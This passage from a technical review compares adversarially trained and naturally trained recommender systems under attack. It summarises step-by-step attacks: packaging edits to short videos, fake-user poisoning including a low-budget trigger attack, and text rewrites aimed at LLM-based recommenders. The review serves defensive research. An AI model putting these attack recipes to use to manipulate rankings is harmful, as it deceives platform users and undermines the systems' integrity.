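| Sports, MMGCN | 0.024% → 0.581% | 0.035% → 0.044% | 0.034% → 0.041% | 16% |
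| Clothing, VBPR | 0.036% → 1.438% | 0.031% → 0.312% | 0.030% → 0.038% | 13% |
| Clothing, MMGCN | 0.014% → 9.134% | 0.014% → 0.036% | 0.015% → 0.032% | 7% |

On the Sports dataset, which has about 35,600 users, the attack on the naturally trained VBPR model put the average target item in about 2,600 users' recommendation lists, up from about 9. After UAT-MC training, the attack added less than one user on average. UAT-MC's weakest result was for VBPR on the Baby dataset, where the attack still more than doubled the target's exposure.

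Most of the protection came from UAT alone. Coordination made a large difference only for VBPR on Baby and Clothing, and the reason is unclear. Against the naturally trained models, coordinating the attack increased the target's final exposure by at most 3.4%, which hardly explains why coordinated training left exposure on Clothing at an eighth of UAT's level. UAT-MC also has an extra setting, α, with 11 candidate values, which gave more chances to find a good configuration. The paper reports averages without confidence intervals.

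A single-step attack would have understated how vulnerable the naturally trained graph network was. On Clothing, one coordinated step raised exposure to 1.9%, while ten steps raised it to 9.1%. The size of the perturbation probably doesn't explain the difference, because the ten steps add up to only 1.25 times the budget.

### When the attack exceeds the training budget

*Band Together* also varied the training budget. The next table shows how many times more users saw the target after a single-step attack on VBPR with a 10% budget.

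| Training budget | Baby | Sports | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (naturally trained) | 5.8 | 258 | 37 |
| 2.5% | 5.6 | 141 | 26 |
| 5% | 5.1 | 25 | 6.2 |
| 7.5% | 3.3 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 10% | 2.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

Training at a quarter of the attack's budget did little, and on Baby even training at half the budget barely helped. In the embedding tests, by contrast, APR kept most of its ranking quality at four times its training budget, although those attacks aimed to damage every list rather than promote one item. MMGCN also held up better. On Sports, training at 2.5% cut the attack's increase in exposure from 11-fold to 1.5-fold.

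No attack in the grid exceeded 10%, so the results don't show how the model trained at 10% would perform against a larger change. Whether 10% is enough depends on how far a real edit moves the features.

### Edits that a video creator can make

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested recommenders against edits to item images and text in *Beyond Covers and Titles*. They studied new short videos, which a platform must rank before anyone has watched them. The creator may change the cover, title and hashtags, together called the packaging, but not the video. The platform compresses, rescales and sometimes crops the cover before the recommender processes it.

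A white-box pixel attack put the target video in the top 500 for 91.5% of the intended audience before compression, but for only 0.6% afterwards. Visible edits survive compression. Wang and colleagues' REAP attack combines captions on the cover, stickers, new colours, crops and hashtags.

1. A language model proposes captions based on titles popular with the target audience.
2. REAP samples 120 combinations of edits and passes each through four random versions of the platform's processing.
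3. It keeps the combination that most improves the video's rank among 500 users.
4. It spends another 80 trials adjusting the position, size and colour of the edits.
5. Wang and colleagues measure the result on 1,000 other users, with new random processing.

The main dataset, MicroLens-100K, has 100,000 users and 19,738 videos. Wang and colleagues attacked 300 new videos, aiming each in turn at fans of games, anime, and film and television, for 900 cases in total. They measured the attacker's gain in rank-percentile points. A gain of 29.2 points means the video moved up by 29.2% of the catalogue, or about 5,800 places.

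They adapted AMR and UAT-MC to perturb the features of the packaging, and added their own method, *strategic training*, which trains on real edits. They made 8,000 pairings of an established video with an unrelated audience and prepared 12 edited versions for each. Every three epochs, they used the current model to find the version that raised the audience's scores most, then trained the model to keep the average score unchanged. A further term rewarded the model for responding when the footage itself changed.

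In the table, reach is the share of the target audience whose top 500 includes the video, and Recall@100 is the share of withheld interactions with new videos for which the model ranks the video in the top 100.

| Wang and colleagues | NDCG@10 | Recall@100, new videos | Attacker's gain | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturally trained | 0.0475 | 0.113 | 29.2 | 1.6% → 12.8% |
| Trained on random edits | 0.0463 | 0.115 | 23.3 | 1.4% → 6.1% |
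| UAT-MC | 0.0413 | 0.142 | 16.5 | 1.1% → 3.4% |
| Strategic training | 0.0409 | 0.114 | 16.4 | 1.5% → 3.7% |
| AMR | 0.0304 | 0.149 | 2.4 | 1.5% → 1.7% |
| Naturally trained, video only | 0.0210 | 0.170 | 0 | 2.9% → 2.9% |

UAT-MC and strategic training removed a little under half of the attacker's gain and lowered NDCG@10 by about 13% and 14%, respectively. AMR removed almost all of the gain but lowered NDCG@10 by 36%.

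Wang and colleagues trained each model with three random seeds and computed 95% intervals by resampling both seeds and target videos. The interval for the naturally trained model starts at 27.6 points. The intervals for UAT-MC and strategic training lie above 11 points, so a substantial part of the attack still worked. Results for individual seeds of strategic training ranged from 13.3 to 19.6 points, all below the naturally trained model's interval. Three seeds give only a rough estimate of the variation.

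The reduction for UAT-MC is much smaller than in most of its original tests. *Band Together* attacked the features within the budget used in training. According to Wang and colleagues, real edits move the features far beyond any budget that preserves ranking quality, which collapsed above ε = 0.1 in their experiments. The models and data also differ, so the larger edits may not explain the whole difference. But the comparison shows that measuring an advantage only with the attack used in training can be misleading.

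Strategic training was also tested without the search for the worst edit. With one seed, choosing a random prepared edit instead of the most effective one left a gain of 23.6 points rather than 19.6. Results vary by about six points between seeds, so this difference could be chance.

### Does protection carry over to new keywords and fonts?

Wang and colleagues repeated the attack with keywords and fonts withheld from strategic training. The attack gained 17.9 points against the naturally trained model, 10.0 against strategic training, 18.9 against AMR and 19.5 against UAT-MC. On these figures alone, AMR and UAT-MC appear to have lost all their protection when the edits changed.

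This interpretation is probably wrong. Both methods train only on perturbed feature vectors, not on captions or fonts, so every edit in the main test was already new to them. Withholding some keywords affects only strategic training. A more likely explanation is that this test used weaker versions of the two defences.

Wang and colleagues also trained AMR and UAT-MC on a second model, which uses only the packaging, with a budget of ε = 0.02 instead of 0.1. These versions gave almost no protection in the main test either, with gains of 30.4 and 30.2 points against 32.0 for the undefended packaging model. The two performed almost identically, as AMR and UAT-MC did with the new keywords, whereas the versions trained at 0.1 differed by 14 points. The paper does not specify which versions it tested on the new keywords. The new-keyword result therefore does not establish that protection failed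 to carry over, because the tested versions may have had almost none to begin with.

The evidence for strategic training is clearer and more favourable. It reduced the gain by 44% for both familiar and new edits, so the protection carried over almost completely. However, the new edits were still captions and hashtags, and a different kind of edit might be harder to resist. The paper gives no intervals for this test.

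A test should attack the same trained model with both familiar and unfamiliar edits and report the two gains together. It should also include edits by honest creators. One variant of strategic training penalised only increases in score, and the attacker's gain on unfamiliar edits fell to −22.7 points because the model marked down any video that looked edited. When honest creators repeated their own title on the cover, their videos fell by 39.6 points under this variant, compared with 6.7 under the standard version and 10.3 with no defence.

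### Leaving the packaging out

AMR's resistance seems to come largely from not using the packaging. When Wang and colleagues replaced half of a video with footage popular with the target audience, the video rose by 9.8 points in the naturally trained model, 24.6 in AMR and 23.6 in the model that uses only the video. The footage affected AMR about as much as it affected the model with no access to the packaging.

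Wang and colleagues combined two naturally trained models, one that ranks established videos using all available data and one that ranks new videos from their footage alone. This design guarantees that the attacker gains nothing. Recall@100 for new videos was 0.164, and NDCG@10 fell by 3%. In these tests, the combination beat all three adversarially trained models on each measure.

The main proposal, Evidence-First Ranking, reintroduces the packaging (the cover and title) but limits its effect. It adds a packaging vector of length at most γ to the video's embedding. Since the user's embedding has length 1, no cover or title can change the score by more than γ, which gives a certified bound on the effect of real edits. At γ = 0.02, the attack gained 5.4 points, with a 95% interval ending at 5.9, and the certified limit on the average gain was 7.5. The guarantee does not cover changes to the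 footage.

The advantage of leaving out the packaging depends on the dataset. On a second dataset, with 3,687 users and 8,779 videos, the footage-only model ranked new videos no better than the naturally trained model with packaging. There, UAT-MC reduced the attacker's gain from 31.6 to 14.9 points but also lowered NDCG@10 by 14%.

Adversarial training does not always reduce accuracy much either. When the recommender also learned an ID embedding for each established video, strategic training reduced the gain from 20.5 to 4.8 points and lowered NDCG@10 by 1%. The ID embeddings probably maintained quality for established videos while the model learned to rely less on packaging.

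### Recommenders built on language models

Recommenders built on large language models receive a user's history and the item descriptions as text in a prompt, so a seller's wording directly affects the result. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack for sellers who know neither the model nor its prompt. The attack infers a likely prompt from public interactions, trains a substitute model on the recommender's answers, and uses that model to rewrite the target's title or description. It also adds fake user histories, so measuring the effect of the text alone would require leaving those out.

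Defences for these systems have focused on the text instead of training the recommender to withstand altered descriptions. In *GuardAgent*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2027) propose a detector that uses a language model to identify manipulated descriptions and updates its written rules after mistakes. They consider detection for such recommenders largely unexplored. *Band Together* mentions another defence that uses GPT-3.5-turbo to rewrite descriptions and remove manipulative wording.

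None of these papers compares an adversarially trained language-model recommender with a naturally trained one under text attacks, so they provide no estimate of the robustness gap for this type of system. The results for VBPR and for short videos are a poor substitute, because those models convert text into a fixed vector before ranking, while a language model can interpret a description in the context of the whole prompt.

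A researcher could adapt strategic training for this comparison by fine-tuning two copies of the same language model on the same interactions. One copy would also be trained on the most damaging of several prepared rewrites of each description. The test would use rewriting methods that were not used to train either copy, along with honest improvements such as correcting spelling or adding a missing product size. It should also include a matrix factorisation model that uses no text, to show how much accuracy the descriptions add and whether they are worth the risk.

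## Testing against fake users in the training data

Unlike doctored photographs and titles, fake accounts can affect any recommender that learns from behaviour, including plain matrix factorisation. Two papers from the team that wrote the survey *Robust Recommender System* compare APR with natural training under this kind of attack. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) introduces the method PamaCF, and *Improving the Shortest Plank* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduces VAT. Both papers give the same figures for matrix factorisation trained with BPR and with APR, so they provide only one measurement of the gap between these models.

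### The procedure

Both papers follow the same steps.

1. Choose the target items. The team used five unpopular items that appeared in practically no genuine user's top 50 before the attack.
2. Create fake users who interact with the targets and with other items. Their number was 1% of the genuine users, or about 299 accounts on Gowalla, 317 on Yelp2018 and 1,419 on the news dataset MIND.
3. Add the fake users to the training data and train both models from scratch. For APR this includes the first stage of ordinary BPR training, since a starting model fitted to clean data would have escaped part of the attack.
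4. Rank the items for every genuine user and measure how often the targets appear.
5. Repeat the experiment. The team ran each setting five times and reported the average.

The usual measure is the target hit ratio:

T-HR@k = (1/|T|) Σ Hₜ/Nₜ over all targets t in T

Nₜ is the number of genuine users who have not interacted with target t, and Hₜ is how many of them have it in their top k. A lower T-HR means better resistance. T-HR is an average over targets, so it can hide large differences between them. On Gowalla, which has 29,858 genuine users in this version, a T-HR@50 of 0.2% could mean that each of the five targets appeared in the top 50 for about 60 users, or that one appeared for about 300 and the others for none. Studies should therefore also report results for each target.

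Researchers should tune settings such as ε and the learning rate on a validation set drawn from the poisoned data, because a real platform has no clean copy of its data.

### Four ways to build the fake users

The papers use two attacks that follow simple recipes and two that optimise the fake profiles. None of the four requires access to the parameters of the model under attack.

- **Random.** Each fake user interacts with the targets and with other items drawn at random.
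- **Bandwagon.** Each fake user interacts with the targets and with very popular items, which links the targets to the histories of many genuine users.
- **DP.** This attack, whose name stands for data poisoning, optimises the fake profiles to promote the targets in recommenders based on deep learning.
- **Rev.** The attacker uses gradients to solve a two-level problem, adjusting the fake profiles in the outer level while a model trains on them in the inner level.

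Random and bandwagon profiles take seconds to generate. The two optimised attacks took hours on an A800 graphics processor for Gowalla and Yelp2018, and DP took several days for MIND. Rev ran out of memory on MIND, the largest of the three datasets, so there is no result for it there.

### Why protection may not carry over

APR trains a model against shifts of at most ε in each embedding, but fake users can move an embedding much further. In the simplified model that Zhang and colleagues use to analyze PamaCF, an item's embedding starts as an average over the users who rated it. If a Gowalla venue had 15 genuine visitors and all 299 fake users checked in there, the fake users would contribute 95% of that average, so the attacker would largely determine the venue's starting embedding.

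APR also cannot distinguish fake interactions from real ones, so it treats a triple of a fake user, the target item and another item like any other triple. Its second loss is low only if the target still scores higher than the other item for that fake user after a worst-case perturbation. APR may therefore learn the planted preference more firmly than BPR does.

Other effects work in APR's favour. Genuine users have not chosen the target item, and APR keeps widening the lead of chosen items over unchosen ones after BPR has nearly stopped. APR also makes the model less likely to fit accidental patterns closely, and a few hundred fake profiles may resemble one. It is hard to predict which effects will dominate for a given dataset and attack.

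### APR against natural training

The table shows the results for matrix factorisation. The last column converts the percentages into the approximate number of genuine users who see the average target in their top 50, first for natural training and then for APR.

| Dataset and attack | T-HR@50, natural | T-HR@50, APR | Change with APR | Genuine users reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla, random | 0.148% | 0.201% | +36% | 44 → 60 |
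| Gowalla, bandwagon | 0.120% | 0.184% | +53% | 36 → 55 |
| Gowalla, DP | 0.201% | 0.034% | −83% | 60 → 10 |
| Gowalla, Rev | 0.246% | 0.261% | +6% | 73 → 78 |
| Yelp2018, random | 0.035% | 0.012% | −66% | 11 → 4 |
| Yelp2018, bandwagon | 0.073% | 0.057% | −22% | 23 → 18 |
| Yelp2018, DP | 0.223% | 0.185% | −17% | 71 → 59 |
| Yelp2018, Rev | 0.153% | 0.098% | −36% | 48 → 31 |
| MIND, random | 0.032% | 0.083% | +159% | 45 → 118 |
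| MIND, bandwagon | 0.169% | 0.068% | −60% | 240 → 97 |
| MIND, DP | 0.023% | 0.008% | −65% | 33 → 11 |

APR reduced the target's exposure in seven of the eleven comparisons and increased it in four. It helped against all four attacks on Yelp2018 but only against DP on Gowalla. In the embedding tests, by contrast, APR lost less than BPR on every dataset and at every budget. Some of the differences in exposure, including the one for Rev on Gowalla, are smaller than the spread between runs.

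The attacks were weak. With 299 fake accounts on Gowalla, the average target reached at most 78 genuine users. The 159% increase on MIND was only 73 more users out of 141,920.

T-NDCG@50 is a version of T-HR@50 that gives more weight to targets near the top of the list. Under DP on Gowalla, it was 0.051% for natural training and 0.006% for APR. If each target counts as the only relevant item, dividing T-NDCG by T-HR gives the typical weight of a target's position, which corresponds to about rank 14 for the naturally trained model and rank 35 or further down for APR. APR thus showed the targets to fewer people and placed them lower in the list, where fewer people are likely to look.

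The result also depends on the architecture. LightGCN is a graph neural network that spreads information along the links between users and items. Training it with APR lowered its T-HR@50 on Gowalla under all four attacks, for example from 0.639% to 0.332% under bandwagon. In the VAT paper, Zhang and colleagues again found lower exposure with APR on Yelp2018 and MIND, apart from a tie at 0.006% under DP on MIND. For NeurMF, which replaces the dot product with a neural network, APR helped against the random and bandwagon attacks, made almost no difference against DP, and doubled the target's exposure under Rev from 0.210% to 0.426%.

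Across all three architectures, APR did better in 20 of 26 comparisons and worse in five. The comparisons share datasets and attacks, so they are not independent, but they suggest that APR helps more often than it harms. The theory in the PamaCF paper predicts that adversarial training lowers the error on genuine users' ratings in a one-item model. The increases in the table are compatible with that prediction, because a model can predict genuine preferences better overall and still show the attacker's item to more people.

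### Why the average misleads

When the adversarially trained model does better than the naturally trained one under some attacks and worse under others, a single summary figure depends on how the researcher combines the results. The four Gowalla results support several conclusions.

| Summary of the four attacks on Gowalla | Result for APR |
|---|---|
| Average T-HR@50 | 5% lower than natural training |
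| Average of the four percentage changes | 3% higher |
| Average T-HR@50 without DP | 26% higher |
| Highest T-HR@50 under any attack | 6% higher |
| Number of attacks with lower T-HR@50 | 1 of 4 |

APR's advantage in the first row comes entirely from one attack, DP. On Gowalla, APR would have looked like an excellent defence if the team had tested only DP, and harmful if it had tested only bandwagon.

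The highest value under any attack is the most useful summary because the attacker chooses the method. By this measure, APR is slightly worse than natural training on Gowalla (0.261% for APR against 0.246%) but better on Yelp2018 (0.185% against 0.223%) and on MIND (0.083% against 0.169%, without Rev). The highest value depends on which attacks the researcher includes, so researchers should always report the full table with it.

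Other defences did not give consistent results either. LLM4Dec, which uses a language model to detect fake users, was trained on examples of random attacks. It reduced T-HR@50 on MIND to 0.020% under the random attack, compared with 0.083% for APR, but was slightly worse than APR under the bandwagon attack. StDenoise, which removes interactions between users and items with dissimilar embeddings, raised T-HR@50 for LightGCN on Yelp2018 from 0.451% to 3.939% under the DP attack. It is designed for accidental noise, and optimised fake profiles may look more consistent than some genuine histories.

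### VAT: larger perturbations for well-fitted users

APR uses the same ε for every user, although most users never see the attacker's item. Zhang and colleagues trained matrix factorisation and LightGCN on poisoned Gowalla data for 300 epochs and recorded every 30 epochs which users had a target item in their top 50. Most users never had one, and almost none had one at all ten checks. For most of the users affected at least once, target items entered and left the top 50 several times, so fixed properties such as history length cannot fully explain who is vulnerable.

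They then grouped LightGCN's users by training loss. Users with a low loss, whose histories the model had fitted well, were more likely to see the target. They argue that a model that fits a user's history closely also learns the false links that fake users create between that history and the target. In one example, a well-fitted user's embedding had a cosine similarity of 0.76 with the target, compared with 0.53 for a poorly fitted user.

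The pattern is a correlation, and well-fitted users may differ in other ways. For example, they may have more mainstream tastes, which would give them more popular items in common with bandwagon profiles. A stronger test would compare users with similar histories but different losses.

VAT (Vulnerability-Aware Adversarial Training) follows APR but gives each user a separate budget, meant to be larger when the model fits that user well. The paper prints the budget as

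εᵤ = ρ σ( ((Lᵤ − L̄)/L̄)⁻¹ )

where Lᵤ is the user's loss, L̄ the average loss and ρ a common maximum. Taken literally, this formula does the opposite of what the text describes. A user with half the average loss would get 0.12ρ, while one with twice the average loss would get 0.73ρ. The −1 is probably meant to multiply the fraction and not to invert it. That version would give 0.62ρ to the first user and 0.27ρ to the second. Anyone who wants to reproduce VAT should check the team's released code first.

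The team also used two users to illustrate the problem with applying a single ε to everyone. With ε = 0.2, APR preserved the recommendations of a user whom the attack did not affect but failed to protect a vulnerable one. With ε = 0.7, it protected the vulnerable user but made the other user's recommendations worse. VAT did well for both, although two chosen users can only illustrate how the method is supposed to work.

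### PamaCF: larger perturbations for longer embeddings

PamaCF (Personalized Magnitude Adversarial Collaborative Filtering) sets the budget from the length of the user's embedding:

εᵤ = ρ σ( (‖pᵤ‖ − average length)/average length )

The idea came from the team's theoretical analysis and a trial with five Gowalla users under the random attack. Each user's NDCG@20 improved as the perturbation grew, then fell sharply past a limit that differed between users. Zhang and colleagues argue that the limit is higher for users with longer embeddings.

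At ρ = 0.9, one of the better settings in their tests, a user with an embedding of average length gets a budget of 0.45. Doubling the length raises the budget to 0.66, and halving it lowers the budget to 0.34. Because the budget grows more slowly than the embedding's length, users with short embeddings still receive larger perturbations relative to that length. The same budget applies to the two items in the user's triple.

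| T-HR@50, matrix factorisation | Random | Bandwagon | DP | Rev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla, VAT | 0.121% | 0.101% | 0.028% | 0.103% |
| Gowalla, PamaCF | 0.070% | 0.064% | 0.021% | 0.079% |
| Yelp2018, VAT | 0.010% | 0.040% | 0.142% | 0.090% |
| Yelp2018, PamaCF | 0.010% | 0.028% | 0.135% | 0.045% |
| MIND, VAT | 0.026% | 0.032% | 0.002% | – |
| MIND, PamaCF | 0.012% | 0.016% | 0.000% | – |

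VAT and PamaCF both scored below natural training and APR in all eleven comparisons, whereas APR scored above natural training in some and below it in others. On Gowalla, the highest T-HR@50 under any attack was 0.246% with natural training, 0.121% with VAT and 0.079% with PamaCF. Both methods also beat the best competing defence when the attacker promoted popular items on Gowalla. PamaCF's score was lower than or equal to VAT's in every comparison, but the scores come from separate papers, neither of which tested the two methods side by side.

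The PamaCF paper reports an average reduction in T-HR@50 of 44.92% in its introduction and 49.92% in its results, while the eleven reductions in its main table average 48.9%. All three figures compare PamaCF with the best competing method for each attack, so none of them measures the gap between adversarial and natural training. Compared with natural training, PamaCF reduces T-HR@50 by between 39% (DP on Yelp2018) and almost 100% (DP on MIND).

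Low loss and long embeddings may identify many of the same users, because BPR tends to lengthen embeddings as it fits them. Choosing the right users may also matter less than the average size of the perturbation. The team points out that the best ρ for PamaCF was larger than the best ε for APR, but the sigmoid roughly halves ρ for the average user, so the two are not directly comparable. A simple control would shuffle PamaCF's budgets among the users. If the shuffled version resisted the attacks equally well, personalisation would not explain the improvement.

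### Fake users designed for the defended model

An attacker who knows that a platform uses adversarial training can design the fake users accordingly. Zhang and colleagues tested VAT against an adaptive version of DP on Gowalla. Compared with ordinary DP, the adaptive attack raised T-HR@50 from 0.028% to 0.033% for VAT, and from 0.034% to 0.049% for the best competing defence. Zhang and colleagues describe VAT as performing better under the adaptive attack, but this is true only of its lead over the competitor. The target reached more users under VAT than it did with ordinary DP, though still far fewer than with natural training, where T-HR@50 was 0.201%.

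They did not adapt Rev because they considered it too closely tied to the loss function. That leaves a gap in the evidence, because Rev was the strongest attack on the naturally trained matrix factorisation model on Gowalla. A researcher could try to adapt it by training the inner model with APR or VAT instead of BPR, though the computation would take much longer. To measure the worst case for both models, the researcher should optimise a separate set of fake users for each and also test each set on the other model.

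### Training with simulated users

Simulating fake users during training would be slow, because each search for the most harmful set would have to account for how the model will retrain on them. An optimised attack takes hours on Gowalla, so a hundred searches would take weeks.

Wu, Lian and colleagues took a different approach in *Fight Fire with Fire* (2021), which introduced adversarial poisoning training. It adds simulated users D* to the training data, chosen to make the loss smaller:

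min_Θ min_{D*} L(Θ, D ∪ D*)

The model and the simulated users both reduce the loss, so neither acts as an attacker in this formula. The simulated users are meant to strengthen the patterns in the genuine data so that the attacker's accounts have less influence. But D already contains those accounts, so simulated users that lower the overall loss could also reinforce some of the planted preferences.

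Neither the PamaCF paper nor the VAT paper compared its method with this one, so their results do not show whether simulated users protect better than perturbed embeddings. A comparison would need another control, a naturally trained model with the same number of extra users copied at random from the genuine data. Otherwise, dilution of the fake accounts could explain part of the benefit.

### Attacks with very few accounts

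A fake-user budget of 1% is unrealistic on a large platform. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *IndirectAD* that it would mean 10,000 fake accounts on a service with a million users. Their attack uses 0.05% or 0.1% and promotes the target item through a second item, the trigger, that is easier to recommend.

1. The attacker trains a substitute model on part of the platform's data.
2. For each candidate trigger, the attacker takes one step of an attack that promotes it, and selects the item for which the attack's loss falls most.
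3. The attacker creates fake users who interact with both the trigger and the target, so that the recommender learns to associate the two.
4. The attacker then optimises the rest of the fake profiles to promote both items.

On a dataset of Amazon book reviews, ten fake accounts put the target in the top 20 recommendations for 1.14% of the intended audience, and five accounts did so for 0.38%. An earlier fake-profile attack had no effect. This measure differs from T-HR@50 in that it uses a shorter list and counts only the users the attacker wants to reach. All the reported percentages for this experiment are multiples of 1/1,050, which suggests an audience of about 1,050 people. If so, ten accounts reached 12 people and five reached four.

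The advantage over the earlier attack may be smaller than the main result suggests. With randomly selected users as the audience, one experiment with ten accounts gave a share of 0.40% for IndirectAD and zero for the earlier attack, while another gave 0.74% and 0.31%. The choice of target items might explain the difference between the experiments. Including the trigger and the target in every fake profile also makes the accounts easier to find. Mao and colleagues reduced this risk by including both in only 30% of the profiles, which lowered the share from 0.74% to 0.40%.

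The three recommenders in these experiments, a matrix factorisation model and two auto-encoders, were all naturally trained, so the results show that a handful of accounts can have an effect but don't measure the gap. Running IndirectAD on Gowalla with a BPR and APR pair would take about 15 to 30 fake users. The outcome is hard to predict. Fewer fake users might move the embeddings by distances closer to APR's ε, but APR could learn the consistent link between trigger and target as readily as a genuine pattern.

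### Certificates against fake users

A certificate of robustness against poisoning must cover every possible set of fake users up to a given number. One way to obtain it is to train many recommenders, each on a small random sample of the users, and combine their recommendations by vote.

Suppose the platform has n genuine and m fake users, and each recommender learns from s users drawn at random with replacement. The chance that a sample contains no fake users is

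q = (n/(n + m))ˢ

Samples without fake users give the same results as before the attack. If a share p of the recommenders voted for item i before the attack, at least qp will still do so afterwards. A target that had no votes can gain at most 1 − q, even if every recommender with a fake user in its sample votes for it. Item i is therefore certain to stay ahead of the target if

p > (1 − q)/q

The table gives this minimum share of votes for Gowalla's 29,858 users.

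| Fake users | Samples of 50 users | Samples of 100 users | Samples of 500 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8% | 1.7% | 8.7% |
| 30 (0.1%) | 5.1% | 10.6% | 65% |
| 299 (1%) | 65% | impossible | impossible |

If k items exceed the minimum, the target cannot enter the top k. Small samples make this easier to prove, but a recommender trained on only 50 people will rank items poorly. At the 1% budget used in the PamaCF and VAT tests, the method probably cannot provide both useful recommendations and a useful guarantee. It is more promising against five or 30 fake accounts, which are the relevant numbers for attacks like IndirectAD.

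PORE, which Jia, Liu and colleagues presented in 2023, also combines recommenders trained on random samples of users. For each user, it guarantees that at least r of the N items recommended without an attack will stay in the list, whatever the fake users do. The value of r falls as the number of fake users grows. The guarantee limits how much of the list an attack can change, but the attacker may need only one place. If r is 9 and N is 10, the target item could still take the tenth place, so the guarantee excludes it only when r equals N.

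Voting also allows a fair comparison between the two kinds of training. A researcher would build one ensemble from naturally trained recommenders and another from adversarially trained ones, using the same samples of users. For each number of fake users, the researcher would count how many genuine users have a top k that the target provably cannot enter. Adversarial training would raise this count if it made the recommenders agree more often on the leading items. Unlike T-HR@k, the result would not depend on which attacks the researcher tried.

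## Separating robustness from accuracy and popularity effects

The fake-user experiments also measured how well each model ranked items for genuine users. On Gowalla, APR did better than natural training under all four attacks, but it also did better without any attack, so some of its apparent robustness is ordinary accuracy. APR also recommends a narrower range of items than BPR, which might make its lists harder to disturb.

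### A lead that predates the attack

The table shows Zhang and colleagues' results for matrix factorisation on Gowalla, averaged over five runs. Recall@20 is the share of a user's withheld items that appear in the top 20 recommendations.

| | No attack | Random | Bandwagon | DP | Rev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall@20, natural | 11.35% | 11.31% | 11.24% | 10.72% | 10.70% |
| Recall@20, APR | 13.06% | 12.93% | 12.90% | 12.95% | 13.13% |
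| APR's lead (points) | 1.71 | 1.62 | 1.66 | 2.23 | 2.43 |
| NDCG@20, natural | 7.16% | 7.20% | 7.11% | 8.17% | 8.19% |
| NDCG@20, APR | 10.65% | 10.52% | 10.50% | 10.59% | 10.72% |
| APR's lead (points) | 3.49 | 3.32 | 3.39 | 2.42 | 2.53 |

Under the random attack, APR's recall is 14% higher than the naturally trained model's. This lead reflects APR's higher accuracy on clean data, where it was already 15% ahead, rather than resistance to the attack. The lead shrank from 1.71 to 1.62 points under attack, a change within the variation between runs. The naturally trained model lost only 0.04 points, because promoting a few items barely affects overall ranking quality, so there was almost no loss for adversarial training to prevent.

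The results on Yelp2018 are similar. APR led by 0.33 points of recall without an attack and by 0.14 to 0.34 points with one.

Relative drops still depend partly on clean accuracy. If an attack lowers two models' scores by 0.02 each, the one that started at 0.12 loses 17% and the one that started at 0.10 loses 20%, so the more accurate model looks more robust. NDCG's rank discount can have the opposite effect. An item that falls one place loses 37% of its value if it started at rank 1, but only 3.5% if it started at rank 10. A more accurate model has more withheld items near the top, so it may look more fragile.

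### An unexplained rise in NDCG

Under the DP and Rev attacks, however, the naturally trained model's recall falls by about 0.6 points while its NDCG rises by one point, so APR's lead widens on recall but narrows on NDCG. Zhang and colleagues do not comment on the rise in NDCG when they discuss these results.

The fake users probably did not cause it. APR, StDenoise and a fake-user detector called GraphRfi trained on the same poisoned data, and the NDCG of each changed by at most 0.12 points. The naturally trained model's ratio of NDCG to recall is 0.63 or 0.64 in the first three columns and 0.76 or 0.77 in the last two, which suggests two sets of training settings. Zhang and colleagues chose the learning rate and weight decay from a list of candidates, and they may have chosen different values for DP and Rev.

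Naturally trained LightGCN shows the same jump on Gowalla, from 8.27% without an attack to 10.10% under DP and 10.25% under Rev. Under these attacks it even beats APR, which scores 9.87% under DP and 9.53% under Rev. Neither NeurMF on Gowalla nor matrix factorisation on the other two datasets shows such a jump.

If different settings are the reason, natural training could probably have reached an NDCG of about 8.2% on clean data too. APR's lead on clean data would then be 30% instead of 49%. Training the natural model with both sets of settings for all five columns would test this.

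### Why accuracy rises here and falls for images

He et al. (2018) reported that APR improved on BPR by 11.2% on average. This average covers hit ratio and NDCG at two list lengths on three datasets, with individual gains ranging from 6% on Pinterest to 19% on Gowalla. The average gain over NeuMF, a naturally trained neural recommender, was only 2.9%, so most of APR's lead in clean accuracy disappears when the naturally trained baseline is stronger.

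Later experiments found widely varying accuracy gains from APR. Anelli and colleagues found that it raised clean nDCG by 19% on LastFM and by 3% on MovieLens. Zhang and colleagues found that it made no difference to the nDCG of matrix factorisation on MIND. It raised NeurMF's nDCG by 3% on Gowalla, but this gain was too small to distinguish from chance given the variation between runs.

In image classification, adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures, a trade-off for which Zhang and colleagues cite both experiments and theory. A classifier trained on altered pixels has to stop using visual details that are informative but easy to alter. APR probably avoids this loss because it leaves the input unchanged and penalises embeddings that rank the training data correctly only at one exact position, which reduces overfitting. Accuracy does fall when recommenders train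 against altered item content, as in the short-video tests, where UAT-MC lowered NDCG@10 by 13%.

Too much adversarial training also reduces accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues raised PamaCF's perturbation limit ρ on Gowalla, accuracy and resistance to fake users improved together, with the best results between 0.7 and 0.9. Raising the weight λ above 1 added little protection against most attacks and gradually reduced accuracy. Because the same settings affect both accuracy and resistance, comparing APR at different strengths does not separate the two.

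### What the PamaCF theorems prove

Zhang and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation of why adversarial training improves both. Their model has a single item and n users, each with a rating r of +1 or −1. A user's embedding u comes from a Gaussian centred on rū with spread σ, so people who like the item cluster around ū and people who dislike it around −ū. The item's embedding v starts as the average of ru over all users. The model predicts a user's rating as the sign of u · v.

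Natural training minimises −Σ r(u · v). Adversarial training adds λ times the same loss, computed with the perturbed vectors u + Δᵤ and v + Δᵥ. Theorem 1 starts from a model that has had t epochs of natural training and assumes

ε < min(‖u‖, ‖ū‖) / (ηλ) and ‖ū‖ much larger than σ

where η is the learning rate. It concludes that at epoch t + 1

P(prediction ≠ r) after natural training > P(prediction ≠ r) after adversarial training

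The probability is over the random starting position of the item's embedding. By Theorem 2, the same conclusion holds when fake users also contribute to that position, provided that no entry of a fake user's embedding exceeds a limit α.

Theorem 1 thus shows that adversarial training outperforms natural training without an attack, and Theorem 2 shows that it does so under attack. Neither theorem compares the sizes of these two advantages. Suppose an attack raised the natural model's error from 10% to 20% and the adversarial model's from 8% to 18%. Both theorems would hold, even though the attack raised each model's error by the same 10 percentage points.

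The limit on ε is also too loose to describe real training. With λ = 1, a learning rate of 0.05 and embeddings of length 4, it allows any ε below 80, but He et al. found that ranking quality fell sharply when ε exceeded 1.

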